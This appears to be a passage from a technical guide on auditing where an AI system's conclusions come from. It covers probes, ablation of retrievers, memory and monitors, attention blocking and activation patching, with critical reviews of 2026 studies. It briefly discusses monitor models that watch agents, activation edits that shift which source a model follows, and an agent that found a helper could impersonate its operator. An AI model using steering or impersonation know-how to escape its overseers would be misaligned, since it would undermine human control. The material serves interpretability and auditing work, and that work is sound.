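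For the first and third models, the auditor can still claim that a document can control the answer when it disagrees with memory, and that memory is enough to produce the answer when there is no document. To make the stronger claim that the document supplied the original content, the auditor would need to show that the model fails a closed-book test under several wordings, with an instruction that allows it to answer from memory.

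### Reading the source from internal states

The four invented models compute their answers differently, so an obvious next step is to look inside the network. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the network's activations. To train one here, they need examples in which they know which source the model used.

Brink and colleagues created such examples in February 2026 by making only one source available to the model. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether the model could recall a name from each. If it could, they removed every mention of the name from the passage, so that the answer had to come from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in and removed a different one. Each passage ended with a cue such as "The [description] is called", and they recorded the model's activations as it completed the sentence. They collected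 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The best probes reached an F1 of 0.96. A simpler probe, which used a weighted average of the layers at the first word of the answer, reached 0.91 to 0.92. It also worked on two other sets of questions without further training, with accuracies of 0.92 to above 0.99. Several controls test whether the probes detect the source or something easier:

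| Control | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that sees only the text | F1 of 0.65 to 0.67 | The wording of the passages gives away part of the label |
| The correct answer appears in an unrelated passage | Simple probe 0.724, more complex probe 0.541 | Both probes partly rely on the answer's words being in the input |
| A known fact with an unrelated passage | 92% labeled as memory | The simple probe does more than detect a passage |
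| Both sources available | 87.1% labeled as document | The simple probe does more than detect that the model knows the fact |

The last row is the Berlin case, where nobody knows the right label. Brink and colleagues take the result to mean that models usually use the document when either the document or memory could supply the answer. The result would look the same if the probe had learned to detect that a relevant passage contains the answer. The training examples can't distinguish these explanations, because whenever the passage contained the answer, it was also the only source.

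The probe seems to track something about how the model works, since errors were up to 70 percent more common when the probe indicated that the model had relied on an irrelevant passage for a fact it had memorized. An auditor could use such a probe to choose which answers to test first, but its label for a single answer is weak evidence when the model could have drawn on either the passage or its memory.

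### The claim about memorized documents and its retest

In May 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed a different signal, based on how a document changes a model's activations. They ran a model with and without the document, subtracted one set of last-token activations from the other, and projected each layer's difference onto the direction in which such differences vary most. This gave one number per layer, which a classifier used to predict whether the document had been in the model's training data. Across nine models, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. The AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen training document higher than a randomly chosen new one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

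Even if this result had held up, it would not have identified the source of an answer, because a model can read a document that it also saw in training and can recall facts from memory while reading one that it never saw. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not determine which source any individual answer came from. They also reported that its performance fell to near chance (0.48 to 0.55) on another dataset, MIMIR.

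A more serious problem with the main dataset was that its training documents were Wikipedia passages from before March 2017, while its new documents dated from after February 2018. In October, Yu and colleagues reported that a classifier using only word counts, with no access to any model, reached an AUC of 0.965 on the same 250 passages, higher than the best of the nine models. The May controls had varied the prompt, shuffled the labels and matched passages by topic, but none of these removes signs of when a text was written.

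The October retest used five Pythia models, whose training order is public, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model was tested at 97,000 training steps. Documents from before that point in the training sequence counted as seen, and later ones as unseen. On 3,994 passages, the signal had an AUC of 0.505 to 0.510, and every confidence interval included 0.5, the chance level. Text-only classifiers also stayed near chance, which suggests that the new dataset doesn't have the old one's flaw.

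The retest removes most of the support for the May claim, but it doesn't prove that no such signal exists. The Pythia models are small, and a model may retain little of a passage it saw only once or twice. A test on the larger OLMo-2-7B gave an AUC of 0.508, but that test could reliably detect only an AUC of about 0.57 or more, so Yu and colleagues call it inconclusive.

### Predicting a choice and controlling it

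The same October experiments had more success with conflicts, where the answer shows which source the model followed. Yu and colleagues compared the model's activations when given the altered passage with those when given the original, then tested which features of the difference predicted whether the model would follow the altered text.

The size of the difference predicted the choice well, with an AUC of 0.960 for Llama on 112 questions, compared with 0.593 for the projection from the May paper and 0.868 for ContextCite. The gap between the probabilities of the two answers was the best predictor, at 0.992. These predictions have little practical use for an auditor, because someone who has run the model on the altered passage can read its answer. They do show that the activations contain information about the choice.

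Whether that information can be used to change the choice is a separate matter. Yu and colleagues left the altered passage in place and pushed the activations at the last token of the prompt along the projection's direction, in one third of the layers at a time. They measured how far this moved the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities toward the intended answer:

| Layers changed | Llama, toward memory | Llama, toward document | Qwen, toward memory | Qwen, toward document |
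|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Middle | 0.314 | 0.298 | 0.342 | 0.321 |
| Late | 0.413 | 0.389 | 0.448 | 0.421 |

None of the early effects differed detectably from zero. The middle and late effects were all larger than those of the comparison changes, such as random pushes of the same size. In separate sets of questions that the models had answered from memory despite the altered passage, the push switched 24 of 110 Llama answers and 20 of 100 Qwen answers to the document's version. When the passage didn't conflict with the model's memory, almost all answers stayed the same.

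The projection was a weaker predictor than size, but it worked better for changing the model's answers. A push based only on size switched none of the 110 Llama answers. A size-based push that used the projection's sign switched 18, which makes the contrast less sharp, but it also disturbed many more answers that had nothing to do with the conflict.

These figures need independent replication. For Llama, the published share of questions that improved is exactly 87.5 percent in all 24 comparisons between the projection and other pushes, even for the early layers, where the average advantage was close to zero. Such regularity is surprising in real measurements.

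Other experiments point to the middle and later layers. Brink and colleagues' simple probe relied mostly on layers 10 to 24 in networks with 28 or 32 layers. Fouilhé and colleagues translated each layer's activations into word probabilities and found that the memorized and false answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. But the network may not make a choice in the layers where information about it can be read. Shih and colleagues could read a claim's stated authority almost perfectly from activations, using a direction learned on a different kind of question. Changing the activations along that direction in any single layer moved the model's choice of source by less than 4 percentage points, while changing the claim's wording moved it by 45 to 49.

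## Removing parts of the system around the model

An auditor who can't look inside the network can still switch off parts of the software around it and see whether the system reaches the conclusion without them. Besides the retriever and the memory store, the components worth testing may include:

- a planner, which divides the task into smaller goals
- a monitor, which watches the run and intervenes, for example by adding a warning to the input
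- prompt assembly, the code that selects, orders and shortens the text the model receives

The auditor can switch off any of these except prompt assembly. The model always needs some input, so the auditor can only replace prompt assembly with a simpler version, such as one that passes everything on in order. The test then goes as follows:

1. For each component, note what text it adds to the input and which model calls it makes.
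2. Write down the inference under test and a rule for recognizing it.
3. Run the complete system many times with the same question, document collection, model version and settings.
4. Switch off one component at a time and repeat the runs.
5. Switch off components in pairs, then in larger groups if there are enough resources.
6. For each condition, record how often the inference appears, as well as how often the answer is correct.

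Average accuracy isn't enough for step 6, because a system can lose the inference under investigation and gain a correct answer somewhere else.

Experiments that remove parts of the system often use too few runs. In *AgenticSTS* (2026), an agent won 3 of 10 games without added skills or memory and 6 of 10 with skills. If the skills had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 37 percent of the time. If the true win rates were 30 and 60 percent, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would require roughly 40 games per condition.

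Switching off a component also doesn't erase what it did earlier. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 95 percent success rate for an agent using only its store of past experience, compared with 97 percent for the full system. But the agent had needed the other components to collect good experience. To measure their full contribution, an auditor would have to rebuild the store without them.

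### When two components cover for each other

Suppose a system concludes that a drug's market exclusivity ends in 2026. It can find the approval year in a retrieved document or in a note it saved last week. These invented figures give the share of 100 runs in which the conclusion fails to appear:

| | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever on | 5% | 10% |
| Retriever off | 12% | 85% |

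Removing memory alone adds 5 points to the failure rate, and removing the retriever alone adds 7. If the effects simply added up, removing both would give a failure rate of 17 percent. The actual rate is 85 percent, and the difference is the interaction:

$$85 - 12 - 10 + 5 = 68 \text{ points}.$$

An auditor who tested only one component at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. The margin of error is about 12 points, wider than for a single removal because the calculation combines four uncertain rates.

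Components can also depend on each other. If the saved note contains only the drug's name, which the system needs for its search, the failure rate might be 80 percent without memory, 82 percent without the retriever and 85 percent without both. Starting from a failure rate of 5 percent, removing memory alone would produce 94 percent of the total rise, and removing the retriever alone would produce 96 percent. These percentages can add up to more than 100, so a high figure for one component doesn't mean that the others contributed little.

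Real systems show signs that one part can cover for another that has been removed. *RecMem* (2026) describes a memory with three stores: the raw conversations, summaries of episodes, and separate facts. Removing the summaries lowered its score only from 81.1 to 79.9, while removing the facts lowered it to 70.6 and removing the raw conversations to 51.9. The paper attributes the small drop to the stored facts partly covering for the missing summaries, so the drop doesn't show that the system didn't use the summaries.

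*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten sets of runs, so removing components can improve a system. Adding reflection to tool use lowered this model's score by 0.072 on one set of 100 questions, but raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score by the same amount.

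Liu also found that an equation with one fixed effect per component explained 92 percent of the variation in the smaller model's scores, and that adding pairwise interactions made its predictions worse. This suggests that interactions may matter less than the invented example implies, at least for average scores. But Liu had only 32 data points for estimating ten interactions, and effects that cancel out across 100 questions may still determine the answer to a particular question.

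### Replacing a component with a placeholder

Removing a component changes more than the information it supplies. The input gets shorter, some instructions may disappear or refer to something missing, and the model may make fewer calls. A sensible test therefore compares three conditions: the component on, the component off, and the component replaced by a placeholder that keeps everything except the useful content.

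| Removal also changes | Matched placeholder |
|---|---|
| Length of the input | The component returns irrelevant text of the same length |
| Instructions | The original instructions stay, and only the content they refer to changes |
| Number of model calls | The call still takes place, but the software replaces its output with neutral text |
| Interruptions | A neutral notice of the same length arrives at the same step |

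If the inference disappears both when the component is off and when a placeholder replaces it, the component's content probably mattered. If it disappears only when the component is off, the cause may be the loss of the extra call or the instructions. If it disappears only with the placeholder, the irrelevant text probably interfered with the inference.

### Separable Pathways: what 94 percent measures

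*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, April 2026) tested agents on a simulated "blicket detector", a machine psychologists use to study how children learn about causes. The machine lights up when certain objects are placed on it. The agent experiments with five objects, then states which ones matter and whether the machine needs all of them or any one of them. In the main condition, the rule changes without warning after a set number of successful activations. The agent has to notice that a rule it had confirmed no longer works, then find the new one.

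They compared three agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- The bare model received only a description of the task.
- The second agent added a "context graph", which guided it through four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying an answer.
- The third agent also had monitors. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the recent messages and scored from 0 to 10 how strongly they suggested, for example, that a reliable rule had stopped working. At a score of 6 or more, the software could add a new stage to the graph and put a notice in the agent's input.

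The study covered 1,085 trials, but its main result comes from the 150 in which the new rule required three particular objects. Agents that answered before the rule changed were always right, while those that answered just after, before seeing any evidence of the change, were always wrong. Alderete and colleagues call the remaining episodes "reasoning-eligible".

| Agent | Correct, all episodes | Answered just after the change | Correct, eligible episodes |
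|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 35 of 50 (70%) | 7 of 50 (14%) | 22 of 30 (73.3%) |
| With graph | 34 of 50 (68%) | 14 of 50 (28%) | 31 of 33 (93.9%) |
| With graph and monitors | 45 of 50 (90%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 41 of 43 (95.3%) |

The researchers credit the graph with 94 percent of the accuracy gain, or 20.6 of the 22.0 points in the last column. But adding the graph lowered overall accuracy by 2 points, while adding the monitors raised it by 22. The graph made agents more likely to trigger the rule change, but many then answered too soon. The monitors' notices mostly prevented these early answers.

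The 94 percent is also imprecise. With so few eligible episodes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the graph's effect runs from about 3 to 38 points, and the interval for the monitors' effect runs from about −9 to 12. The components also affected which episodes became eligible, so the last column doesn't compare the agents on equivalent episodes.

No agent had monitors without a graph, so nobody can calculate the interaction between the two. Alderete and colleagues argue that the monitors need a graph to modify, but they could have given the bare model the monitors' notice alone. They also don't report a test with a neutral notice, so it isn't clear how much of the monitors' benefit came from the notice's content and how much from the interruption.

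### What the logged trigger shows

When the rule-change monitor fires, the log records the step and the score, so an auditor knows which step to examine. Across five sets of runs, the full agent found the new rule only after the monitor fired, and 132 of 136 firings came before a correct answer. Alderete and colleagues conclude that firing was necessary and nearly sufficient for the agent to adapt.

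The bare model's results are a serious problem for that conclusion. Without a monitor, the model found the new rule in 73.3 percent of eligible episodes, and in 79 of 81 when the new rule was easier. The monitor therefore doesn't have to fire for the model to infer the rule. In the full agent, the monitor may always fire before the inference because it reads the agent's own messages. If the agent writes that a combination has stopped working, the monitor may fire while the agent is already revising its hypothesis.

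The lower bound on the probability of necessity gives a rough idea of how often the added components made the difference. With success rates of 0.953 for the full agent and 0.733 for the bare model,

$$PN \ge \frac{0.953 - 0.733}{0.953} \approx 0.23.$$

If the components never turned a success into a failure, this value is exact, and the bare model would have succeeded in the other 77 percent of cases. The estimate treats the two groups of eligible episodes as comparable, which they may not be.

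For a single successful run, the firing shows when the software announced the change, but not whether the agent needed the notice. An auditor could find out by replaying the run from that step several times with the notice and several times without it. The notice tells the agent that the rule appears to have changed, so if the agent depended on it, Haiku inferred the change and Sonnet only had to work out the new rule.

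### The same component with a stronger model

Sen, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos*, built a memory system for assistants that have to recall months of conversation. It stores the original conversations and a separate index of events with their dates. The researchers removed one component at a time and tested the system on 116 questions with two models:

| Removed | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Accuracy with Claude Opus 4.6 |
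|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.1% | 94.8% |
| Event index | 58.6% | 92.2% |
| Search guidance written for each question | 78.4% | 94.8% |
| Keyword search | 80.2% | 83.6% |
| Search by meaning | 77.6% | 87.1% |

Removing the event index lowered GPT-4o's score by 34.5 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by only 2.6, a difference of three questions that could easily be chance. Both models could still search the conversations the events came from, so the stronger model could presumably work out the dates itself. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds for another, and should repeat the test when a provider updates the model.

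Removing the search guidance didn't change Claude Opus 4.6's overall accuracy, but the model answered one fewer question correctly about information spread over several conversations and one more about dates. An auditor who checked only overall accuracy would miss the effect on the lost answer.

### Components that share a working state

Some components are hard to remove separately because they all read and change the same notes. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that reconstruct cyberattacks from computer logs. It compared a model alone, a model with retrieval, and a full system that added structured memory, reflection and checks that evidence supported each step. On 12 cases, the share of relevant evidence that the agent saw but left out fell from 40 percent for the model alone to 31 percent with retrieval and 5 percent with the full system. Accuracy in ordering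 the attacker's actions was 78, 76 and 94 percent, respectively.

The researchers declined to credit any single part of the full system because the parts share a reconstruction of the attack that changes as the system works. Turning off memory, for example, also changes the material the checks receive, so the result reflects both changes. Treating the parts as one layer supports a narrower but more defensible claim, that the layer as a whole improved ordering and the use of evidence on these cases.

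An auditor who needs more detail can look at individual operations instead of whole components. *MEMTRACE* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a way to do this for failures in memory systems. The method adds recording code to the system and builds an execution graph, which connects each operation, such as extracting a fact or updating a note, to the data it read and produced. An auditor can then follow a user's preference from the message where the user stated it to a later update that wrongly overwrote it.

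The method looks for the earliest decisive faulty operation. This is an operation whose output is wrong even though every operation before it in the graph worked correctly, and correcting that output would make the final answer correct if every later operation worked correctly. A language model starts from the question and the messages most likely to contain the answer, then follows the graph forward until it finds the fault.

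With this method, GPT-5.4 identified the right operation in 38 percent of 160 failures that people had diagnosed by hand, compared with 19 percent when it read the log as plain text. A variant that searched the operations by keyword reached 46 percent.

Deng and colleagues don't correct the operation and rerun the system, because that would be expensive and later operations might fail anyway. The link between the operation and the failure is therefore inferred. The diagnoses are still useful on average. When the researchers used them to rewrite one memory system's prompts, its score rose from 59.1 to 66.7, while rewriting without them lowered it to 44.7. To confirm a diagnosis for one conclusion, an auditor would have to replace the suspected operation's output and rerun what follows. The search also starts from a known correct answer, so it can't be applied unchanged to a conclusion whose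 truth is in doubt.

### Crediting one inference to one feature

A memory or monitoring feature can be active without helping the agent, but developers often credit it with an insight because the log shows it was active at the time. In another condition of the blicket experiment, the machine lit up only 70 percent of the time even with the right objects on it. The full agent's monitor for unreliable results fired in 77 percent of its episodes, but the agent was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the bare model.

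Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, offers a good test case. Springdrift is an agent that runs continuously and keeps ten permanent stores of records. In every cycle, the software also adds a "sensorium" to its input, a short summary of the time, current tasks, recent performance and the state of its helper agents. Over 23 days with a single operator, the agent made some impressive diagnoses, and Brady describes five episodes and notes what "enabled" four of them. These are three of the four:

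| Episode | Credited to | How strong the case is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found that its activity records were incomplete | Stored activity records and tools for searching them | Fairly strong, since the agent had to compare those records to find the mismatch |
| In an email, it mentioned a conversation from that morning's web session | Memory shared across email and web | Fairly strong, if the email itself did not contain the information |
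| It discovered that a helper agent could impersonate the operator | The sensorium's view of delegated work, and the agent's ability to reason about its own design | Weak |

In the first two episodes, the agent used information it apparently could have got only through the credited feature. This is good evidence that the feature supplied the information, but not that it produced the reasoning that followed. The third episode has no such evidence. Brady writes that the agent noticed odd patterns in the conversation, and the agent described the problem as "invisible to my telemetry". The agent may have worked out the fault from the conversation alone.

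No ablation supports any of these notes, as Brady acknowledges. Brady presents the episodes as illustrations, chosen from 98 log entries that matched diagnostic keywords. Brady also reports that before the sensorium existed, the agent gave generic greetings and delegated work without information about the state of its helpers. That informal comparison concerns different behavior, and other parts of the system may have changed in the meantime. The sensorium is present in every cycle, including those in which the agent missed something, so its presence during a successful diagnosis doesn't show that it helped.

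Springdrift's design would make a proper test unusually practical. By default it saves its complete state every five minutes, so someone could restore it to just before the agent discovered the impersonation problem. They could then run it 20 times in each of five conditions, with simulated versions of its email and other outside tools:

- everything on
- the sensorium off
- the sensorium replaced with irrelevant text of the same length
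- long-term memory off
- both the sensorium and long-term memory off

People who don't know which condition produced each run would then judge whether the agent had identified the fault. If the agent succeeded in 15 of 20 runs with everything on, but in only 3 with the sensorium off and 4 with the placeholder, Brady's note would have solid support. If it succeeded about 15 times in each of the five conditions, the model could probably find the fault from the conversation. The conditions should also be run on a version of the system without the fault, because an agent that often reports vulnerabilities will sometimes be right by luck.

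## Disabling layers and attention inside the model

An auditor with the model's weights can leave a document in the input and disable only the parts of the network that might have carried its content to the answer. If the conclusion then disappears, those parts may have carried the content, but if the conclusion remains, another part may have carried the content instead.

### Four ways to edit a run

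Let $D$ be the original input and $D'$ the same input with the document replaced by an irrelevant passage of equal length. As before, let $L = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of the original answer. The document's total effect is $L(D) - L(D')$. The auditor edits the network's computation and measures how much of this effect the edit removes or restores.

Layers are fairly easy to edit because each one adds to the numbers it receives. If $h_k$ is the list of numbers for one token as it enters layer $k$, then

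$$h_{k+1} = h_k + a_k + m_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the output of attention and $m_k$ the output of the feed-forward part.

| Edit | What the software does | Effect on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Skip layer $k$ | Passes $h_k$ on unchanged at every position | $L(D) - L(D;\ h_{k+1} = h_k)$ |
| Replace the output of component $c$ | Puts a chosen value $v$ in its place | $L(D) - L(D;\ c \leftarrow v)$ |
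| Block attention from step $i$ to document tokens $j$ | Sets the attention scores $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ in the chosen layers | $L(D) - L(D;\ s_{ij} = -\infty)$ |
| Copy activations | Runs $D'$, but gives $c$ the value it had in the run on $D$ | $L(D';\ c \leftarrow c(D)) - L(D')$ |

In the first three rows, a positive result means disabling the part made the answer less likely. In the last row, it means the copied values restored some of the answer's lost probability.

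*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists the usual values for replacing a component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation with its value on a different input. Zero is the simplest choice, but some components never output anything close to zero in normal use, so later layers may receive numbers unlike any they received in training.

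Blocking works because a head turns its scores into weights that add up to 1. A score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of zero, and the other weights grow so that the total is still 1. A head that gave 60 percent of its attention to the document now gives all its attention to other text, and this shift alone may disturb the answer. A useful control is therefore to block attention to an irrelevant passage that receives a similar share.

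Copying activations, or activation patching, takes two runs. The auditor stores the activations from the run with the document, starts the run without it, overwrites the chosen activations and lets the remaining layers continue. The share of the document's effect that returns is

$$\frac{L(D';\ c \leftarrow c(D)) - L(D')}{L(D) - L(D')}.$$

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.95 with the document and 0.10 without it, a difference of 5.14 in log-odds. If blocking attention lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.80, it removes 1.56, or 30 percent of the effect. If copying one layer's activations from the run with the document into the run without it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30, it restores 1.35, or 26 percent of the effect.

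The calculation is unreliable in the Berlin case because the denominator is close to zero. An auditor can instead use the passage altered to name Bonn and measure $\log P(\text{Bonn}) - \log P(\text{Berlin})$. This shows which route the altered passage's influence takes through the model, but not where the original answer came from.

### Removing a whole layer

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed the layers of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time. On a key-value retrieval test, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while removing any later layer made almost no difference. They conclude that the model's ability to retrieve lies mainly in its early layers.

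Removing one of the same early layers also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by up to 30 points. Every later layer builds on the output of these early layers, so removing an early layer could break almost any answer. If an auditor skipped layer 1 and the model no longer reached its conclusion, that would be very little evidence that the conclusion came from the document.

How much a layer appears to matter also depends on how researchers score the answer. When Song and colleagues compared the probabilities of the listed options on MMLU, a set of exam questions, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in performance. An auditor should therefore have the model generate some answers rather than rely on log-odds alone.

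The effect of removing a layer also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single layer can sharply lower scores in mathematics and programming while summaries stay about as good as before. If a conclusion requires a calculation, skipping a layer might disrupt the arithmetic even though the model still has the correct figures from the document.

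### Blocking attention to the document

Blocking attention tests more directly how information travels from the document to the answer, because only attention moves information between positions. A narrow block also leaves the feed-forward layers and all other attention running. Researchers call this method attention knockout, and *Map the Flow* (2025) credits it to Geva and colleagues in 2023.

Researchers first applied knockouts to retrieval in 2024. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) used them with two other methods on LLaMA-2 and Phi-2. When the input included a passage, information flowed to the last token from the answer word in the passage, and less flowed from the subject of the question. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) reports similar results but notes that its passages were short and synthetic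 and contained the answer only once.

Newer experiments block attention over a range of layers and add controls. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks attention in windows of four consecutive layers and, as a control, blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers. *VLA-Trace* (2026) gives a sensible rule for interpreting the results. If blocking every layer destroys the behavior but blocking any single window has little effect, the information probably travels through many layers. If blocking one narrow window causes a large drop, those layers may be a bottleneck.

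The layers that matter differ between studies. In *METER* (2026), blocking attention from the answer options to the evidence in shallow layers hurt Qwen3-4B's performance, while blocking it in deep layers made no difference. But in *Attributing Response to Context* (2025), the attention heads in Qwen2-1.5B that changed most when the key sentence was missing were mostly in the higher layers. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so an auditor should test windows of layers throughout the network.

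A document can also influence the later layers without determining the answer, which the model instead takes from memory. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) asked models about football transfers and translated intermediate activations into scores for the player's old and new clubs. When Qwen3-8B gave an outdated answer despite having the right page, the new club scored higher early in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the final layers.

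### How later tokens carry a document's content

Blocking the answer's attention to a document removes only the direct path between them. In the sample log, doc_9 comes after doc_4. As the model processes doc_9, attention can copy information about doc_4 into doc_9's positions, and the answer can then attend to those positions. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) calls the tokens on such a path relay tokens. *CASE* (2026) shows that when a model writes reasoning before its answer, blocking attention from the answer to the instructions removes the direct dependence, but the stored activations of the reasoning can still contain information from the instructions.

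*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) measured both routes in a model that answers questions about images. The "shape token" held information the model needed to choose the right letter at a later colon.

| Tokens that could not attend to the shape token | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| Only the colon | 99.7% |
| Only the tokens in between | 90.6% |
| All later tokens | 25.3% |

An auditor who ran only the first test would probably conclude that the shape token was irrelevant. Either route was nearly enough on its own, as when two documents state the same fact.

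Van Dort and Heuss gave a model the same question about Uganda with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. Copying the activations at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or break the citation. Information from the document had apparently passed into the question's tokens before the model began to answer.

An auditor should first block attention to the document from every later token in every layer. This has nearly the same effect as deleting the document, except that the other text keeps its position. If the conclusion disappears, narrower blocks can show which route mattered. To find out whether the document's content reached step 4 directly or through step 3, the auditor can block attention to the document from step 3 alone, from step 4 alone, and then from both, regenerating the steps each time.

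The block also has to apply while the model processes the prompt. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports that disabling heads during both prompt processing and answering did much more damage than disabling them during answering alone, because the model had already gathered some of the evidence before answering.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) applies the method to a model's written reasoning. It blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the probabilities of later sentences change. This assumes that the block doesn't make the model behave abnormally, so the paper compares the results with those from resampling the text, which doesn't need that assumption.

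### When a document suppresses memory

A document may influence an answer by stopping the model from recalling something else. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, tested models that accept both text and images. Each question concerned a person, building or artwork, and a retrieved statement contradicted what the model had learned. They blocked attention from the tokens naming the subject to the retrieved statement, starting at the first layer and extending the block to later ones. They measured

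$$M = \log P(\text{memorized answer}) - \log P(\text{document's answer}).$$

When the question named its subject in text, the block kept the subject's tokens from attending to the statement and shifted the models strongly toward the memorized answer. Restoring the original feed-forward outputs at those tokens undid most of the shift, even with the block still in place. The statement had therefore worked largely by suppressing the feed-forward parts that recall facts.

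Blocking attention had little effect when a picture identified the subject. Paraselli and colleagues think the models took longer to recognize the subject from a picture, so the suppression came too late. Gemma-3-12B gave the memorized country for a building in 83 percent of cases when shown a picture and 2 percent when given the name.

An auditor should therefore track the memorized answer and the document's answer separately. If the intervention makes the memorized answer more likely, the document may have been suppressing it, and the measured effect isn't only the loss of copied text.

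### Heads that copy from the context

Some attention heads, called retrieval heads, seem to specialize in copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) credits Wu and colleagues with discovering them. The original test hides an answer in a long irrelevant text and looks for heads that attend to each word of the answer as the model writes it. Retrieval heads usually make up less than 5 percent of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026).

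*Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) extended the idea to agents. It gave them retrieved records of earlier runs, then disabled the ten highest-scoring heads in Qwen-2.5-7B and the top five in Llama-3.1-8B. The agents lost much of the benefit of those records, while disabling the same number of random heads had little effect. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses text from models with disabled retrieval heads as training data to improve how models handle long inputs.

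These heads are good candidates to examine, but disabling them tests the model's copying in general rather than its use of one document. Blocking only their attention to that document is more precise. The original scoring also counts only word-for-word copying, so it can miss heads that help the model paraphrase a source or reason from it. A list of heads that works for one question may not work for another. Fouilhé and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues, who found that "context heads" and "memory heads" can switch roles when the conflict between text and memory changes slightly.

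### Exchanging activations between context and memory

In a September 2026 experiment, Shih and colleagues used pairs of prompts that made the same false claim with high or low authority. They swapped values that had occurred naturally in two runs rather than deleting any.

1. They took prompts in which the claim and the model's memory agreed, and averaged the activations for high and low authority separately. The difference between the averages gave a direction, $s$.
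2. For each conflicting pair, they measured how far the activations of the two runs lay along that direction, $z_H$ and $z_L$.
3. They gave the low-authority run the high-authority value, using $h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s$, and made the opposite change to the other run.
4. They did this at eight layers and counted how often the model followed the claim.

If $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the original rates of following the claim, and the arrows mark runs that received the other run's values, the score is

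$$\text{Gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}.$$

The combined effect of the two changes in the exchange was 68 percent of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, 56 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 30 percent in OLMo-2-7B. Because the formula adds both effects, a complete reversal would score 200 percent. On average, each change moved the model's behavior by 34, 28 and 15 percent of the gap, respectively.

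The evidence from the controls is strongest for Qwen, where the effect was about seven times that of the best direction in one set of comparison directions. The ratio was only 2.9 in Llama and 2.2 in OLMo. A stricter kind of comparison came within a factor of 1.2 of the effect in Llama and was only marginally weaker in OLMo.

The researchers then tried a second task with Qwen, asking what objects are made of instead of what color they are:

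| Questions | Direction learned from | Values taken from | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Materials | Materials | 57% |
| Materials | Colors | Materials | 9% |
| Materials | Materials | Colors | 68% |
| Colors | Colors | Colors | 74% |
| Colors | Materials | Colors | 21% |

The values transferred well. Average values closed 70 to 77 percent of the gap on materials, so an individual prompt's value seems to add little beyond marking authority as high or low. The directions did not transfer well, so an auditor would have to learn a new one for each kind of question. The method also works only when the text conflicts with the model's memory.

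It may also be easier to make a model copy than to make it recall. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) pushed the activations of three models with 1 or 2 billion parameters along a similar direction. A strength of 3 could induce copying, but restoring recall took a strength of 30. At 100, the models no longer wrote coherent text. An edit that fails to bring back a memorized answer may therefore have been too weak, but a much stronger one can make the output incoherent.

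Removing a component and restoring it can also give different estimates of its importance, because a head may be necessary for a citation but not sufficient to produce one. When van Dort and Heuss corrupted one head in layer 15, the model lost more than 60 percent of its tendency to cite. Restoring any single head in a run that lacked a relevant document typically brought back only 10 to 30 percent.

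### Self-repair

Disabling a component can have little effect because other parts compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer caused another to make up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair for many heads in later layers, though it was usually incomplete.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, which relies mainly on three attention heads to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Disabling all three lowers the score difference between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Disabling the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

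One way to find backup heads is to measure each head's effect with the main heads working and again with them disabled, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that examined only the intact model. If a conclusion stays the same after a block, an auditor can use the same approach by keeping the block in place and disabling other candidates one at a time.

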